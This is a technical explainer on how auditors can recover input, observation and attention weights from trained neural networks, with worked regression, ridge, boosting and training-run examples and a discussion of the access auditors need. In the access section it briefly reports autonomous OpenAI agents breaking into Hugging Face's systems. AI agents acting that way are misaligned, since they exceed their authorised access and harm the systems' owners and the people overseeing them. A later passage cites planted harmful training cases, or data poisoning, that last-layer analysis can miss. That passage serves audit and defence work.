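# Recovering the effective weights and attention of trained neural networks for auditing

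## What effective weights are and which ones an audit needs

An effective weight is a number for how much something counts in a particular output of a trained model. It can apply to part of the current input, such as last month's inflation rate in a forecast, or to a past case from the training data, such as the autumn of 2008. Neural networks store parameters rather than effective weights, so anyone who wants the effective weights has to work them out from the parameters and often from other material as well.

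Researchers disagree on whether anyone can recover a neural network's effective weights on past cases. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *A Transparent Alternative to Neural Networks with an Application to Predicting Volatility*, write that networks discard their training data, so "it is impossible to observe the effect of an observation on a prediction". Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, recover a weight for every past observation from neural networks and use them to explain forecasts of inflation and GDP growth.

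### What a network stores

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output through many small calculations, each done by a node. A node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The nodes sit in layers, and each layer's results are the next layer's inputs. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The last layer is usually the simplest. In a network that predicts a quantity, it takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's results. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat it as an ordinary linear prediction from features that the earlier layers generate.

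Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The training program predicts the outcome of a past case, measures the error and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The program then nudges every parameter in the direction that shrinks the error and goes on to the next case. A full pass through the data is called an epoch, and a training run usually has many. Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Once training ends, the network runs without the training data.

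Czasonis and colleagues used such networks to predict stock market volatility. Their best network had 14 input variables and ten layers of 100 nodes, or about 92,500 parameters. For the first forecasts, they had 165 months of data to train it on. These included October 1987, the month of the crash, but none of the parameters is the weight of that month.

The parameters do not show how much an input variable matters either. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, and outputs 2 × max(0, 3a − b), where max(0, ·) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Halving the outer 2 to 1 and doubling the inner weights to 6 and −2 changes every stored number but leaves the output the same for every possible input. A parameter may therefore be large only because one in an adjacent layer is small. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters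 and Yu, 2025) surveys many such transformations, including swapping two nodes along with their connections and others specific to transformers, the networks behind language models.

Even with the parameters fixed, the effective weight depends on the input. At a = 1 and b = 0, the small network's node is active and a small rise in a raises the output by six times as much, so the effective weight of a is 6. At a = 0 and b = 1, the node is off and a small change in a does not change the output, so the effective weight of a is 0.

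Counting parameters is no better a guide. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) examines linear models with more parameters than training cases, fitted by the standard rule of choosing the smallest coefficients that match the data. The data determine only as many dimensions of such a model as there are cases, however many parameters it has.

### One prediction split two ways

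Linear regression is in effect a network with only a last layer. In a three-case example, the past inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their outcomes are 1, 2 and 4. Least squares without an intercept (a constant term) minimizes the sum of squared errors, which gives coefficients of 4/3 for the first variable and 7/3 for the second. For a new input of (2, 1), the prediction is 2 × 4/3 + 1 × 7/3 = 5.

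The coefficients 4/3 and 7/3 are the input weights. Multiplying each by the value it applies to gives the contributions, 8/3 and 7/3, which add up to the prediction.

The same 5 also splits up by past case. Write the past inputs as the rows of a matrix X, the past outcomes as a column y and the new input as a row x₀. The prediction is then

x₀ (X′X)⁻¹ X′ y

where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged. The last three factors, (X′X)⁻¹X′y, are the coefficients. But one can just as well group the first three, x₀(X′X)⁻¹X′, and get a row of three numbers, one for each past case. In the example, X′X has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and x₀(X′X)⁻¹ comes to (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 0) into each past input gives 1, 0 and 1. These are the observation weights, and 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5.

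Goulet Coulombe and colleagues stress that, in a linear model, a forecast from correlations between variables is exactly equal to a forecast from closeness to past cases, because both come from the same calculation with the multiplications grouped differently.

Curth and colleagues give the general form of a prediction at a new input x₀ as a sum over training cases, s₁(x₀)y₁ + s₂(x₀)y₂ + …, where the weights s depend on x₀. Some methods compute these weights as a step towards the output, including nearest-neighbour averaging and relevance-based prediction, the alternative that Czasonis and colleagues propose. For other methods, someone has to derive them. According to *LGB+* (2026), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, most machine learning predictions have this form, including those from gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees).

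The term "weighted average" in that paper is slightly loose, because the weights in the example sum to 2. This is possible because the model has no intercept. With an intercept, least-squares weights always sum to 1. Observation weights can also be negative, when a past case looks like the opposite of the present one.

A weight and a contribution can give quite different impressions. The first and third cases both have weight 1, but one contributes 1 to the prediction and the other 4. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that a model of economic data may put heavy weight on a calm period whose outcomes were close to the long-run mean. When the data are centred on that mean, the contribution of the whole period is negligible.

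One can also weigh a third thing, the parts inside the network. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components such as single nodes. They argue that all three use much the same techniques, though separate communities developed them under different names. An auditor who reads "attribution" in a report should check which of the three it means.

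### Contributions and removal effects

If someone objects to the first case and it is removed, the prediction rises from 5 to 6, although subtracting the case's contribution of +1 would give 4. The prediction rises because the model is refitted to the remaining cases, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Setting both coefficients to 2 fits their outcomes exactly, so the new prediction is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6.

| Past case | Outcome | Observation weight | Contribution | Change in the prediction if deleted |
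|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | +4 | −1 |
| Sum | | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The last column gives the removal effects, which are the changes in the output when one case is deleted and the model is retrained. They are surprising because retraining changes all the other weights. Without the first case, the weights on the remaining two go from 0 and 1 to −1 and 2. The first case had an outcome of 1, below the fitted value of 4/3, so deleting it raises the first coefficient.

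A case's contribution is how much the prediction would change if the case stayed in the data but its outcome were set to 0. If the first outcome had been 0 instead of 1, the prediction would have been 4. This holds because least-squares weights depend only on the inputs. In a neural network, the outcomes also shape the learned features, so it holds exactly only if those features are kept fixed.

So "the first case added 1 to the forecast" and "the forecast would have been 1 higher without the first case" are both true. If a reader wants to know how the forecast would change without the first case, an auditor who gives them the first statement misleads them about the direction of the effect.

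Removal effects can also mislead when cases resemble each other. Adding a second copy of the first case to the data changes the prediction to 4.8. Deleting one copy then raises it by 0.2, while deleting both raises it by 1.2, so someone who deletes one case at a time would conclude that neither copy matters much. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that leaving out one case removes only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with others stays in the training set.

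They also take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the effect of leaving out 50 training examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2 small, an early, small language model. It took 2,550 training runs on a set of only 1,024 text sequences, because each of 50 random seeds needed one run on the full set and 50 runs with one example missing. The repeats average out the randomness of training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the effect of a single deletion is highly sensitive to this randomness. Retraining a full-size language model once per training example is infeasible.

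Influence functions estimate a removal effect from gradients and from the curvature of the total error around the trained parameters. In the three-case example, the influence function estimates an effect of +1/3 for the first case, but the true effect is +1. The gap comes from leverage, which is how far the model's fitted value for a case moves when that case's own outcome moves by 1. The first case has a leverage of 2/3, and the true effect is the estimate divided by 1 minus the leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) build this correction into the estimate in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. In their tests on simple classifiers for images, text and sound, plain influence functions typically underestimated the size of the effect.

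### Five tests for a set of weights

Many methods produce what looks like a list of effective weights. Five tests help an auditor decide what a given list can be used for.

The easiest check is whether the weights sum to the model's actual prediction, or miss it by an amount that the auditor reports. In the example, the contributions pass, since 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The removal effects sum to 0, but this isn't a defect, because they aren't defined to sum to the prediction. Passing is weak evidence that the weights are right, since weights of 5, 0 and 0 would also pass.

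Another question is whether the weights are uniquely determined. In least squares they are, because they have to reproduce the prediction for any outcomes those three inputs might have had. Only 1, 0 and 1 do this, so 5, 0 and 0 are ruled out. Explanations of networks often lack such a condition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a 0-or-1 input reaches the output through two internal pathways, A and B, and either is enough. "The model uses A" and "the model uses B" both fit every output, and they are equally small, so choosing the smallest explanation does not help. An intervention can distinguish them from the truth. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. The paper argues that without such an experiment, researchers should report that either pathway suffices.

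The third test, whether the weights predict the effect of interventions, usually matters most in an audit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this test into a definition of faithfulness. The auditor names a family of interventions and a tolerance, and the scores must predict the observed effects within that tolerance. Training must also have prepared the model for these interventions. Otherwise the auditor is measuring how the model behaves on strange inputs. The choice of family matters a great deal because the observation weights in the example perfectly predict the effect of changing a recorded outcome but get the sign wrong for deleting the first case.

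It also matters whether a person can read the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this legibility: a researcher should be able to inspect the explanation, name it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The book distinguishes legibility from faithfulness, since a feature that looks clean on a dashboard may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. Weights are usually hard to read because there are too many of them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that one coefficient means almost nothing in a regression with 150 correlated variables, whereas a few decades of quarterly data give a list of past cases that an economist can go through by date. They concede that such a list doesn't help when the data set is large and has no natural order.

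Last, an outsider should be able to reproduce the weights. "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion," writes Mahale (2026) in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which tests circuits, a popular kind of explanation, against that standard. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name, trying 15,840 combinations of analytic settings, all taken from published tools. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file with a regulator. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

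Even when the most influential setting, the evaluation metric, was fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. The experiment covered one small model and one task, and circuits are attributions to components, so the figure does not apply to input or observation weights. But anyone who recovers weights can use the same experimental design, rerunning the method under every defensible setting and counting how often the conclusion changes.

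Effective weights can be unique without being reproducible. For example, the observation weights of a least-squares model are unique, but an outsider cannot reproduce them without the training data.

### Which question needs which access

The choice of weighting follows from the question, and the question also fixes what the auditor has to ask the developer for.

| Question | What to compute | Three-case example | Access needed |
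|---|---|---|---|
| How would the output move if this input were different? | Input weight | 4/3 and 7/3 | Outputs only, with enough queries; parameters make gradients available |
| How much of the output goes back to each input? | Contribution of each input | 8/3 and 7/3 | As above |
| Which earlier words did a transformer average over at this step? | Attention weight | None | Parameters, or a record of internal activity |
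| Which past cases make up this prediction? | Observation weight and contribution | Weights 1, 0, 1; contributions 1, 0, 4 | Parameters and training data |
| How did each past case move the output in the course of training? | Observation weight from the whole training run | None | Training data, saved checkpoints and training settings |
| What would the output be if this case had never been in the data? | Removal effect | +1, 0, −1 | Training data, training code and computing power to retrain; parameters and training data for an estimate |

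An auditor who has only the parameters cannot recover anything beyond the third row. A model trained on two cases, (1, 0) with outcome 4/3 and (0, 1) with outcome 7/3, has the same coefficients as the three-case model, 4/3 and 7/3, so the two models agree on every input. But at (2, 1) the two-case model's observation weights are 2 and 1. Querying or inspecting the model therefore cannot show which data set it was trained on. Czasonis and colleagues are right that someone who has only the network cannot recover an observation's weight. They disagree with Goulet Coulombe and colleagues about what someone who has kept the data can do.

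The usual labels for access can therefore mislead. Black-box access means queries and outputs, and white-box access means access to the model's internals, but sources disagree on whether that includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data, the checkpoints and the training configuration as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to the parameters, the architecture and the internal activity, and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. An auditor with a contract for "white-box access" could therefore find three of the six rows unavailable, or four if the developer also withholds internal records.

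The three rows are those about past cases, which all depend on the training data. The fourth is attention, which is also lost if "internal records" covers both the parameters and the network's internal activity. It is safer to ask for each item by name. Casper and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results otherwise.

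More queries or more computing power can sometimes make up for shallower access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to the hidden layers was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Neither task involves past cases, for which the two-case model above shows that queries cannot replace missing training data.

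In practice, auditors often get much less access than any of this. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An auditor who can neither query a model nor obtain its parameters cannot compute even the input weights in the first row.

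## Recovering weights on past observations from the last layer

An auditor who has a network's parameters and training data can get a weight for every past case by fitting one extra regression. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat the features entering the last layer as given, so that the last layer is a linear regression on those features, and there is a known formula for a linear regression's observation weights. The last layer must be linear, but the layers before it can have any architecture.

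### The procedure

1. Run every training case through the trained network and record the numbers that enter the last layer. With N cases and m features, this gives a table Ψ with N rows and m columns.
2. Do the same for the new case j, which gives a single row ψ.
3. Fit a ridge regression of the past outcomes y on Ψ. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients, so a larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero.
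4. Try different values of λ and keep the one whose predictions for new cases come closest to the network's own.
5. Compute the observation weights, w = K_j(K + λI)⁻¹.

Here K is an N × N table that holds the inner product of the features of each pair of training cases, which is the sum of the products of matching features. K_j is the row of inner products between the new case and each training case, and I is the identity matrix.

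With a single training case, the weight in the formula is the inner product of the new case with the old one, divided by λ plus the inner product of the old case with itself. With no penalty (λ = 0), a new case identical to the old one gives a weight of 1, and an exact opposite gives −1. A positive λ moves both towards 0. With many training cases, the matrix inverse in the formula also corrects for how much they resemble each other.

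Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that the search for λ takes less than two seconds on an ordinary computer for samples of the size they use.

### Why the two ridge formulas agree

Textbooks give the ridge coefficients as (Ψ′Ψ + λI)⁻¹Ψ′y, which makes the observation weights ψ(Ψ′Ψ + λI)⁻¹Ψ′. This looks different from the formula in step 5, but the two are equal. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

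(Ψ′Ψ + λI)Ψ′ = Ψ′(ΨΨ′ + λI)

because each side is Ψ′ΨΨ′ + λΨ′. Now multiply from the left by the inverse of the first bracket and from the right by the inverse of the second:

Ψ′(ΨΨ′ + λI)⁻¹ = (Ψ′Ψ + λI)⁻¹Ψ′

Multiplying both sides on the left by ψ completes the derivation, since ΨΨ′ = K and ψΨ′ = K_j. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reach the same result using the matrix inversion lemma, a standard identity for rewriting inverses.

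Both inverses exist whenever λ is above zero, so the auditor can use whichever requires less computation. The textbook version inverts an m × m matrix, and the other inverts an N × N matrix. In the paper's inflation forecasts, the last layer had m = 400 features and the training data covered N = 235 quarters, from the second quarter of 1961 to the end of 2019, so the N × N matrix K was smaller.

### The three-case example again

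Suppose the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example are now last-layer features, with the same outcomes of 1, 2 and 4. The new case has features (2, 1). K then has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and K_j is (2, 1, 3).

| Penalty λ | Weights on the three cases | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.97 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.75 | 3.875 |

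When λ = 0, K has no inverse because its third row is the sum of the other two. The textbook formula still gives the weights in the table, and so does a generalized inverse of K. If the network's output for the new case is 4.87, the auditor selects λ = 0.1 and reports weights of 0.94, 0.03 and 0.97.

The report should also define λ, because software packages scale it differently. By default, macroforecast, a separate library that implements part of the method, multiplies λ by the number of training cases in ridge regression but not in kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative. An auditor who enters 0.1 for ridge regression on the three cases therefore gets a penalty of 0.3 and a prediction of 4.62. The library does not yet cover neural networks, so the auditor has to write that code or adapt the authors' code.

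### Why the ridge regression is an approximation

If training ran until no change to the last layer could reduce the error, the last-layer coefficients θ would satisfy Ψ′(y − Ψθ) = 0. This condition defines least squares, so a regression with λ = 0 would reproduce the network's predictions exactly. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest thinking of training as alternating between finding the best last layer for the current features and finding the best features for the current last layer.

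Developers usually stop training before that point, when the error on held-out data no longer falls, because further training would fit noise. Each update also uses a small random batch of cases (32 in the authors' network), so the coefficients keep fluctuating. Their network also uses dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the nodes at each training step, so the last layer learned from slightly different features from the ones the auditor extracts.

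Ridge regression is a reasonable substitute because a ridge penalty and early stopping both shrink the coefficients, most strongly in directions where the features vary little. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that when the training time equals 1/λ, where λ is the ridge penalty, the expected error of the early-stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. But this bounds only the average error, and two methods can be about equally accurate while weighting past cases differently.

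How well the substitute reproduces the network is more direct evidence. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report a replication accuracy "always higher than 99%", usually with a small λ, but they do not define accuracy where they give this figure. An auditor who repeats the exercise should report the largest gap between the substitute's predictions and the network's, in the units of the forecast.

### A matching prediction does not prove the weights

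In the example, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ + 4w₃ = 4.87, which is one equation with three unknowns. For the authors' forecasts, there are 235 unknowns. The procedure returns a single answer only because it considers a single family of weights, with one set for each λ.

A different training method can produce the same output with different weights. Suppose the developer kept the three cases' features fixed and trained the last layer by gradient descent in tiny steps, starting from coefficients of zero. The true weights after time t are ψ(Ψ′Ψ)⁻¹(I − e^(−tΨ′Ψ))Ψ′. At t = 0.94, the output is 4.87 and the weights are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.94. The ridge regression with λ = 0.1 matches this output but gives the middle case a weight of 0.03. If the middle case's outcome had been 3 instead of 2, the output after the same training would have been 0.17 higher, more than five times the increase that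 the ridge weight implies.

The paper's procedure chooses λ to match a whole set of new cases, which gives some protection against this. In the example, a second new case with features (0, 1) would reveal the problem, because the early-stopped network predicts 2.03 and the ridge regression predicts 2.23. A match above 99% across many forecasts is therefore much better evidence than a match on one. Still, even a perfect match on every possible input would only show that the two models have the same coefficients. The weights depend on how those coefficients would have changed if the past outcomes had been different, which can't be determined from the predictions. An auditor with the training code can check a weight directly by changing one past outcome, retraining only the last layer with the original settings, and comparing the change in the output with the weight.

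Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that the developer could also remove the approximation by keeping the network's features, replacing its last layer with a ridge regression and tuning λ for forecasting instead of imitation. The weights would then be exact, given the features. The paper leaves open whether such a model would forecast as well as the original.

### Averaging over several networks

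Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives different features and somewhat different forecasts, so forecasters often average several networks. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues average 30, each trained on a random part of the data. The networks' weights on past quarters can be averaged because they all refer to the same quarters, whereas the features cannot, because the tenth feature of one network is unrelated to the tenth feature of another. The auditor runs the procedure on each network and averages the 30 lists of weights, using zero for any quarter a network did not train on. Multiplying each averaged weight by its quarter's outcome and summing the results gives the averaged forecast, apart from the error introduced by the ridge approximation.

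An average can hide differences between networks. A quarter with a weight of 0.1 in every network has the same average as one with 0.3 in ten networks and 0 in the other twenty. Reporting the spread as well takes almost no extra effort. The spread isn't a confidence band, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues still listed confidence bands as future work in March 2026.

### Networks that predict a probability

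A network that forecasts whether a recession will come passes the last layer's sum through a sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train such networks on log-loss instead of squared error, and log-loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. The best coefficients have no closed-form solution under log-loss, so the auditor can't separate the past outcomes from the other terms and read off w.

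Goulet Coulombe and colleagues instead use gradient descent to fit a logistic regression with one coefficient αᵢ for each training case. Each case contributes αᵢ multiplied by its proximity to the new case. These contributions add up to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a recession to the probability of no recession. They do not add up to the probability itself. A contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 95% only to about 98%, so a contribution's apparent effect on the probability depends on which cases the auditor adds first.

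*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already decomposed a network's pre-sigmoid output this way, into a sum of last-layer proximities, each multiplied by a coefficient.

These contributions differ in kind from a weight multiplied by an outcome. Ridge regression has both, so the two can be compared there. In ridge regression, αᵢ is the case's residual (its outcome minus the fitted value) divided by λ. With λ = 0.1, the three cases have coefficients of −3.20, −2.29 and 4.52. Multiplying these by the proximities 2, 1 and 3 gives contributions of −6.39, −2.29 and 13.55. Multiplying the observation weights by the outcomes gives 0.94, 0.06 and 3.87. Both lists add up to 4.87, but the first case's contribution is negative in one and positive in the other. An auditor who compares a report on a recession probability with one on an inflation forecast therefore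 needs to know which kind of contribution each contains.

### Weights from random forests and boosted trees

Tree-based models need no substitute regression. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the new case's leaf. If that leaf holds five training cases, each has a weight of 1/5 and all others have 0. A random forest averages many such trees, so its weights are the averages of the trees' weights. They are never negative and always sum to 1. If each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, the auditor also has to count how often each case was drawn. The method also works for forests that predict a probability, such as that of a recession, because the share of recessions in a leaf is an average.

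Boosting is harder because each tree fits the errors left by the previous trees. Suppose three past cases have outcomes 1, 2 and 4, and each tree's prediction is added in full. The first tree groups the first two cases together and puts the new case with the third, so it predicts 4 for the new case and leaves errors of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the past cases. The second tree groups the new case with the last two and adds their average error, 0.25, for a total of 4.25. The second case's error is half its own outcome minus half the first case's outcome, so the weights on the three outcomes are −1/4, 1/4 and 1. The first weight is negative even though each tree only takes averages.

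Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, compute the weights on past outcomes for models with any number of trees. For models trained on squared error, these weights reproduce the prediction exactly. They also give the exact effect of changing a past outcome, provided the trees keep their structure. Boosted classifiers trained on log-loss generally have no such weights.

They also tested whether the weights identify the training cases whose removal changes a prediction most. On 20 data sets, they removed up to 2% of the training cases, choosing those with the largest weights for a given prediction, and retrained the model. On 14 of the data sets, this changed the prediction more, on average, than removing the cases chosen by any competing method, and on 18 no competing method did significantly better. So for boosted trees, observation weights are useful for choosing which cases to remove in such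 experiments, even though they aren't designed to measure the effect of removal.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this algorithm for their boosted models. They also tried the neural network method, treating each tree's output as a feature in a ridge regression, and found it less precise. Boosting adds trees one at a time and never readjusts the earlier ones, so it doesn't move their coefficients towards the least-squares solution.

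*LGB+* extends the weights to a model that alternates between trees and small linear corrections. Each observation's weight is the sum of a linear part and a tree part. In the model's unemployment forecast for mid-2009, the four quarters to early 2009 had a combined weight of 0.35, mostly from the linear part. The 1974–75 recession had a weight of 0.24, with contributions from both parts.

### The features also depend on the outcomes

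The last-layer weights treat the features as fixed, and a small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the raw inputs are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network's first layer has a single node and no nonlinear function. After one training step from weights of zero, the node's weights are proportional to X′y = (5, 6). The learned feature is then 5a + 6b, up to scale, which equals 5, 6 and 11 for the training cases and 16 for the new case.

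A least-squares last layer on this feature predicts 5.36, with observation weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.97. Based on these weights, changing the first outcome from 1 to 0 should lower the prediction by 0.44. But with that change, the same training step would produce the feature 4a + 6b, and the prediction would fall by 0.57 to 4.79, so the weight leaves out about a quarter of the effect.

Geertsema and Lu prove that, for a broad class of networks trained from end to end, no fixed table of weights turns the outcomes into the predictions for every possible set of outcomes. The exception is a network whose features stay fixed while a linear method fits the last layer, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues assume. Boosted trees require a similar assumption, that the splits stay fixed, because the outcomes also determine where the trees split.

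Goulet Coulombe and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that, by the end of training, the last layer is close to the best linear fit to its features, however those features were learned. They interpret the weights as proximities, meaning how similar two periods are in the trained network's features. This interpretation doesn't require the features to stay the same under different outcomes. It supports a statement such as "the forecast rests on the late 1970s", but not a claim about what the network would have predicted if outcomes in the late 1970s had been different.

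The assumption is riskier when auditors are looking for bad data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that a network's last layer is rarely at an optimum when training ends, and that methods confined to it can miss influence that is obvious elsewhere. It cites experiments by Hammoudeh and Lowd in which attackers planted harmful training cases. With the same network design and data set, some attacks showed up clearly in the last layer and others only in the first. A last-layer weight near zero therefore doesn't show that a suspicious case was harmless. To establish that, the auditor needs weights that also count how the case changed the earlier layers during training.

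## Recovering weights on past observations from the whole training run

Training changes every layer of a network in steps. If an auditor knows how far each step moved a prediction and which training cases were responsible, they can add up the steps to get observation weights that cover the earlier layers as well as the last.

### How one step moves a prediction

The output for a given input has a gradient with respect to the parameters, just as the error does. With squared error as the loss, a training step on a past case shifts the parameters along that case's output gradient, in proportion to its error (the outcome minus the current prediction). The shift also moves the prediction for every other input. For a small step, a new input's prediction moves by

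learning rate × tangent kernel × error

where the learning rate is the step size that the developer chose. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two output gradients, one for the new input and one for the training case. It is large when both outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero when a step on one case leaves the other prediction alone.

As an example, the model f = θx has a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0. The training inputs are 1 and 2, and their outcomes are 1 and 3. The learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The gradient of the output with respect to θ is x, so the tangent kernel of two inputs is their product. For a new input of 2, the kernel is 2 with the first training input and 4 with the second.

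At the start both predictions are 0, so the errors are 1 and 3. The first case moves the new prediction by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second moves it by 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, which brings it to 1.4. After this step, the errors are 0.3 and 1.6. The second step adds 0.06 and 0.64, which brings the prediction to 2.1.

### From errors to outcomes

These movements multiply errors, but observation weights have to multiply outcomes. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) converts the movements into weights by substitution. Each error is an outcome minus a prediction, and earlier training steps built that prediction from the outcomes.

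After the first step, the weights on the two outcomes are 0.2 and 0.4 for an input of 2, and 0.1 and 0.2 for an input of 1. The errors in the second step are therefore y₁ − (0.1y₁ + 0.2y₂) and y₂ − (0.2y₁ + 0.4y₂). Multiplying these errors by 0.2 and 0.4 and summing gives 0.1y₁ + 0.2y₂, the second step's change to the prediction for an input of 2. Adding this to the first step's weights gives 0.3 and 0.6, so the prediction after two steps is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.1.

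In general, the weights after step t are

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + η kₜ (I − Sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the row of weights for the new input, η is the learning rate, and kₜ is the row of tangent kernels between the new input and each training case, with zeros for cases that the step did not use. Sₜ₋₁ is the table of the training cases' own weights after the previous step, and all weights start at 0.

| Steps | Weights on outcomes | Weight × outcome | Total movement from errors | Prediction |
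|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.20, 1.20 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 1.8 | 0.26, 1.84 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 2.4 | −7.44, 10.24 | 2.8 |

Both ways of splitting the prediction among the training cases add up to the prediction, but only the weights converge as training continues. At the best fit, θ = 1.4, the model still overshoots the first outcome by 0.4 and undershoots the second by 0.2. Every further step therefore adds −0.08 to the first case's total contribution and +0.08 to the second's. The prediction doesn't change, but the two totals grow without limit in opposite directions. An auditor who finds "the contribution of each training case" in a report needs to know which of the two splits it refers to.

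The prediction can also include a term left over from the network's initial prediction. If θ had started at 1, the prediction after two steps would be 2.6, of which 2.1 comes from the outcomes and 0.5 from the initial prediction of 2. Longer training removes this term in this example. In a larger network some of it can remain, because an input whose gradient is orthogonal to those of the training cases keeps its random initial prediction. The auditor should report the size of this term, since no past case accounts for it.

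The scaling of the loss also affects the prediction. Jeffares and colleagues average the loss over the cases in a step, as most software does. With the same learning rate of 0.1, averaging would halve each step here and give a prediction of 1.225 after two steps.

### How closely the sum matches the network

The final prediction equals the initial prediction plus all the changes during training. The telescoping model of Jeffares and colleagues approximates each change as the output gradient times the change in the parameters. This approximation is exact for f = θx, but not once parameters multiply each other.

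For example, the two-layer network f = abx has one node per layer. It starts with a = 1 and b = 0 and trains on one case (input 1, outcome 1) with a learning rate of 0.5. After two steps, it predicts 0.84 for an input of 1, while the telescoping sum gives 0.81. The 0.03 difference is the change in a times the change in b during the second step, so it shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) proves that the total error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound.

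Their proof requires smooth functions, which excludes networks built on max(0, ·), so the evidence for those networks is experimental. Jeffares and colleagues trained a three-layer network of this kind, 200 nodes wide, to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using 1,000 small images. They compared the telescoping sum with the network's output on 1,000 other images. The average gap was negligible at small learning rates. A single linear approximation around the starting parameters, the usual shortcut in theoretical work, was worse by orders of magnitude.

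The result depends on the training settings, though. Adam, a widely used training rule that rescales the step for each parameter, makes larger updates and needs a lower learning rate for the same accuracy. A related experiment with unusually large starting parameters required cutting the original learning rate to a tenth and increasing it gradually over the first 100 steps. An auditor can't change the learning rate of a network that someone else has already trained, so the auditor has to measure the gap on the actual run. If the gap is large, the method is unsuitable for that network.

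### Whole-run weights still depend on the outcomes

In the two-layer example, the weight on the single outcome is 0.81. Raising that outcome from 1 to 2 and training again raises the prediction by 1.41. The weight is about 40% smaller than this effect because the recursion uses the kernels from the original run, whereas the higher outcome makes b larger after the first step, which increases the tangent kernel in the second step from 1.25 to 2.

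Jeffares and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, which is consistent with Geertsema and Lu's proof that such networks have no fixed table of weights. Neither this method nor the last-layer method gives the exact effect of a different outcome unless the kernel stays constant throughout training.

### Are trained networks kernel machines?

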